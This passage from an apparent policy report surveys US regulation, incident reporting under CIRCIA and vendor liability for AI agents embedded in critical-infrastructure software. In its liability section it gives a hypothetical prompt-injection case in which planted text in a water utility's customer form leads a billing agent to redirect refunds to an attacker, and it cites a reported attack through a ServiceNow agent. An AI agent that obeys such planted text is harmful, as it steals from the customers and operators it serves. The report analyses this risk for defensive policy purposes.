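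The final three practices in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. These are also voluntary.

### NIST's unfinished standards

NIST, the federal standards institute, could give buyers firmer contract terms, but its work on agents is incomplete. Its consultation on agents' identities is still open, and in January 2026 it asked the public for information on securing agents.

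A separate NIST project could eventually affect binding rules. In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. One would cover single agents and another would cover groups of agents. Federal agencies already have to apply controls from that catalogue to their systems, and FedRAMP bases its requirements for cloud services on it. If the White House or FedRAMP made an agent overlay compulsory, vendors would have to meet it to keep selling to agencies. There is currently no NIST certification for agents that a utility could require from a vendor.

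### Binding rules and what they leave out

Each rule in the table reaches some embedded agents, but none was written for them.

| Rule | Who must comply | Does it reach the vendor? | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Vendors of cloud services that hold federal data, and the agencies that use them | Yes, as a condition of sale | The same vendor's products for utilities, hospitals and banks |
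| Electricity reliability standards | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | Only through the utility's contract | Most local distribution and office software |
| Health-data rules (HIPAA) | Healthcare providers, insurers and vendors that handle patient data for them | Yes, directly | Agents that handle no patient data |
| Bank oversight | Banks and some of their service providers | Partly | Many ordinary software vendors, and thefts that interrupt nothing |
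| Incident reporting under CIRCIA, not yet in force | Under the 2024 draft, about 316,000 organisations | Large vendors probably, small ones often not | Prevention, because the rule covers only reporting |

**Federal agencies.** FedRAMP reviews general controls such as access limits and logging. Its baseline appears to have no control specifically for prompt injection. A vendor must report significant changes to an authorised service, and adding an agent would probably count as one.

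Purchasing rules leave a larger gap. OMB, the White House budget office, issued rules for buying AI in April 2025, but they don't cover common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. A ticketing product with an agent could arguably be covered or exempt. In January 2026, OMB also withdrew a government-wide requirement that vendors attest that they develop software securely. Each agency now decides what proof to ask for.

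Starks (2026) reported in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified federal information are close to completion. Contractors would have to follow NIST security standards and report breaches within 72 hours. CISA can also issue directives that bind civilian agencies, but not private utilities or their vendors. Its November alert cited one such directive, on prioritising security updates.

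**Electricity.** The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and a federal commission approves them. The strictest cover computer systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that opened breakers would be part of such a system. A maintenance-ticketing agent normally wouldn't be, and an agent that reviews the next day's outage requests, like the one at the California grid operator, probably wouldn't be either.

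The supply-chain standard requires utilities to plan for risks from the vendors of their more important systems. The plan must include how vendors will tell the utility about incidents and known flaws. But the standard doesn't dictate contract terms or penalise vendors for breaking them.

**Health.** Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a vendor that handles patient data for a hospital is a "business associate" with its own legal duty to protect the data. Subcontractors that handle the data are business associates too, so the duty can extend to a model provider that receives patient records from an agent's vendor. No other rule in the table regularly covers the whole chain of suppliers that handle the data.

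The rule is slow, however, because it gives a business associate up to 60 days after discovering a breach to notify the hospital. Whether it applies also depends on the data an agent handles, not on what the agent can control. An agent that schedules repairs to a hospital's ventilation system may never handle a patient record, yet an attacker who controls it could force an operating theatre to close.

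Federal bank regulators said in joint 2023 guidance on managing suppliers that a bank remains responsible for work it hands to others. Regulators can also examine companies that perform certain banking services. A bank must notify its regulator of a serious incident within 36 hours. A covered service provider must notify its bank customers as soon as possible if an incident has disrupted service, or probably will, for at least four hours. A data theft like the one through Salesloft's Drift product might not trigger the provider's duty to notify, because customers' service continued while the attacker copied their records.

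**Water.** The water utility in the example has fewer obligations than any of these organisations. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computer systems, and to prepare an emergency plan. The law doesn't set security standards for their software. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to routine inspections in 2023 but withdrew the requirement that October after several states and water associations sued.

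### Reporting incidents to CISA

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting duties don't begin until CISA issues a final rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. It was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

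Under the draft, covered organisations would have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believed it had occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The draft would cover most organisations in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that exceed the government's size limit for a small business. It would cover some others, including certain hospitals and defence contractors, whatever their size. Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, cites an estimate that 316,000 organisations would be covered. About 72,000 of them are defence contractors and subcontractors, which already report incidents to the Pentagon.

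CISA could subpoena an organisation that failed to report, and the government could take it to court. Covered organisations would also have to keep logs and other evidence for two years. The government could not use a report as evidence in an enforcement action or release it under freedom of information law. These protections would cover the report but not the underlying incident.

The draft would require operators to report break-ins that come through a cloud provider or another supplier, so it would cover thefts like those through Drift. But an operator's 72 hours start only when it has reason to believe something happened. Cloudflare learned on 23 August 2025 that it was a victim, 15 days after the thefts from Drift's customers began. If the rule had been in force and had applied to Cloudflare, its report would have been due by 26 August. If Salesloft had had the same duty, CISA could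 have received a report by about 23 August, because Salesloft had revoked the tokens on 20 August. CISA could have used those three days to warn hundreds of other customers.

A small vendor might have no such duty, even if hundreds of operators relied on it. The final scope could also differ from the draft. The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the government had not released the final text and that outsiders did not know how much CISA had changed it.

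Industry's main complaint is duplicate reporting. AMPYX CYBER's *CIRCIA Harmonization* explains that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. Hospitals would have to meet CISA's deadline as well as HIPAA's, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the rule to existing requirements.

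The White House's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed how to get operators to describe attacks voluntarily, without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). A 2015 law already protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but in mid-November it was close to expiring, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Associations of infrastructure operators have asked Congress to renew the law for ten years (Geller, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026).

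Even full reporting might not show how much harm embedded agents do. CISA's new reporting form includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, but the changes Mascellino describes don't include a question about AI agents. An investigator could file an incident involving a hijacked agent under any of several headings, and nobody could later count such cases.

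### Who pays when a vendor's agent does harm

Suppose an attacker plants text in the water utility's online customer form. The vendor's billing agent reads it and replaces the bank details on 3,000 accounts, and refunds averaging $150 go to the attacker. The utility spends $450,000 to pay its customers again and $350,000 on investigators, letters and extra call-centre staff, for a total loss of $800,000. These figures are invented, but the division of losses that follows is typical of business software.

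A vendor's liability to its customers depends mostly on the contract. Vendors commonly cap it at the past year's fees, though customers with bargaining power sometimes get a higher cap for security failures.

| Limit on the vendor's liability | Vendor pays | Utility pays |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fees, $200,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Three years' fees, for security failures | $600,000 | $200,000 |
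| No limit | $800,000 | Nothing |

To recover even the smaller amount, the utility would have to show that the vendor broke the contract. The vendor might reply that nobody broke into its systems and that the agent used permissions the utility had granted. When Aaron Costello reported his attack through one of ServiceNow's agents, the company similarly said the product was working as intended. The best evidence would be the vendor's record of the agent's run, which the utility may have no right to see.

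Compensation is harder to collect when many utilities share a vendor. If the same malicious text worked at 300 utilities and the vendor owed each one $200,000, its total liability would be $60 million. A mid-sized software company may have neither the cash nor the insurance to pay that. A utility is therefore least likely to be paid in full when one failure affects many of the vendor's customers at once.

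The utility has even less recourse against the model provider, because the two have no contract and the vendor's own contract with the provider probably limits liability too.

A utility can also sue for negligence, but courts in many states won't let a business use a negligence claim to recover purely financial losses that its contract already covers. Delta Air Lines is testing such limits in a lawsuit that few water utilities could afford. It blamed CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 for losses of about $500 million, while CrowdStrike said the contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue several claims, including gross negligence, without deciding whether Delta was right.

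The utility's customers could sue the utility, the vendor or both. Their claims would be stronger if someone were physically hurt, since courts are usually more willing to award damages for injury than for lost money. The law is less settled on whether online software counts as a product. If it does, it would be easier to hold the maker responsible for a defect.

Reporting duties would depend on what the attacker had the agent do. Every state has a data breach law. If the agent had exposed customers' names and bank account details, the water utility would probably have to notify them, and the vendor would have to notify the utility. If the agent had only created false work orders, the utility would probably have no federal duty to tell anyone until CIRCIA takes effect.

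The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability for agents in their policies. This is worth doing because it settles who inside a utility must act, but an internal policy can't make a vendor pay.

### What the accord and the bills would change

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September 2026, would barely change what U.S. rules require of vendors, agencies and operators. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A software vendor could use the results to choose a safer model provider, but a utility would gain no right to compensation.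 The accord also leaves out most companies that sell business software.

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A utility or its customers might then have a claim against the model provider, which usually has more money than the vendor. But if courts treated a hijacked agent as following the attacker's instructions, as the October guidance does, the provider could argue that the agent's actions were not "unintended" and the law didn't apply. The proposal was still a discussion draft in early December, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

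The other two main bills, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, concern the evaluation and release of powerful models. They could make models safer, but they would change little about the utility's dispute with its software vendor.

### CISA's staff and its place in AI policy

Operators need help to follow voluntary guidance, and CISA has fewer people to provide it. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that the agency has lost about a third of its workforce under President Trump and has scaled back its help to operators. At a Senate hearing on 19 November, Trump's nominee to lead the agency, Palantir executive Michael LoSapio, avoided questions about budget and staffing (Geller, 2026, *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*).

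CISA has also been absent from public discussions of the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. In May, before the task force existed, former White House cyber coordinator Michael Daniel raised a similar concern in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). He said CISA would normally help policymakers understand threats but lacked "the bench strength" to do so.

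The administration says the work will get done in other ways. The task force says it will ensure the government protects Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, wants to hire people with broad knowledge of infrastructure instead of specialists in one sector. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," he told reporters (Geller (2026), in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). CISA also helped write both of the year's guidance documents on agents, so the administration has not shut it out of AI policy entirely.

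A smaller agency can still publish good advice, but direct help is harder to provide with fewer staff. Generalists may be more useful than specialists when one software failure hits several sectors. In its 2024 draft rule, CISA expected CIRCIA to bring in more than 200,000 reports through 2033, or about 25,000 a year over eight years and 100 every working day. If the agency can't read them quickly enough to warn other operators, the rule will add paperwork without its main benefit. Johnson reported that a proposal to make AI the next critical infrastructure sector names CISA as the sector's lead, which would add to the agency's work.

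### Arguments over mandatory vendor duties

The best argument for binding rules on vendors is that vendors control most of the defences but have less reason to spend money on them if contracts leave most of the loss with their customers.

Regulating vendors could also take less work. If 500 utilities each spent 20 hours assessing the same agent, they would use 10,000 hours and still see only what the vendor chose to show them. An auditor with access to the code might do a better job in 400 hours. The audit would help small utilities most, because they have the least power to negotiate with vendors.

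Opponents can point out that nobody yet knows exactly what to require. The six agencies describe security practices, evaluation methods and standards for agents as immature. A law requiring input filters in 2024 would have locked in a defence that researchers later defeated in most tests. Compliance also costs small vendors proportionately more than large ones, so strict rules could push utilities towards fewer suppliers and make common-mode failures worse. Some vendors might stop serving small utilities or raise their prices. Heavy liability could also discourage companies from sharing information about attacks, the fear behind the task force's discussion of legal protection.

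These objections apply much more strongly to rules on how to build an agent than to duties to disclose. A vendor doesn't need a finished NIST standard to tell customers within 72 hours that someone stole their tokens, to ship a new agent switched off, or to hand over the record of a run after an incident. Disclosure also has drawbacks, since an early report may be wrong and too many minor notices could lead people to miss the important ones. But Salesloft's first notice about Drift shows the problem with letting the vendor decide what a warning contains.

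Experience with health data suggests that a binding duty does not guarantee security. Change Healthcare was subject to HIPAA when attackers entered through a remote-access system that lacked multi-factor authentication. The rules at the time required the company to verify users' identities but did not specifically require multi-factor authentication.
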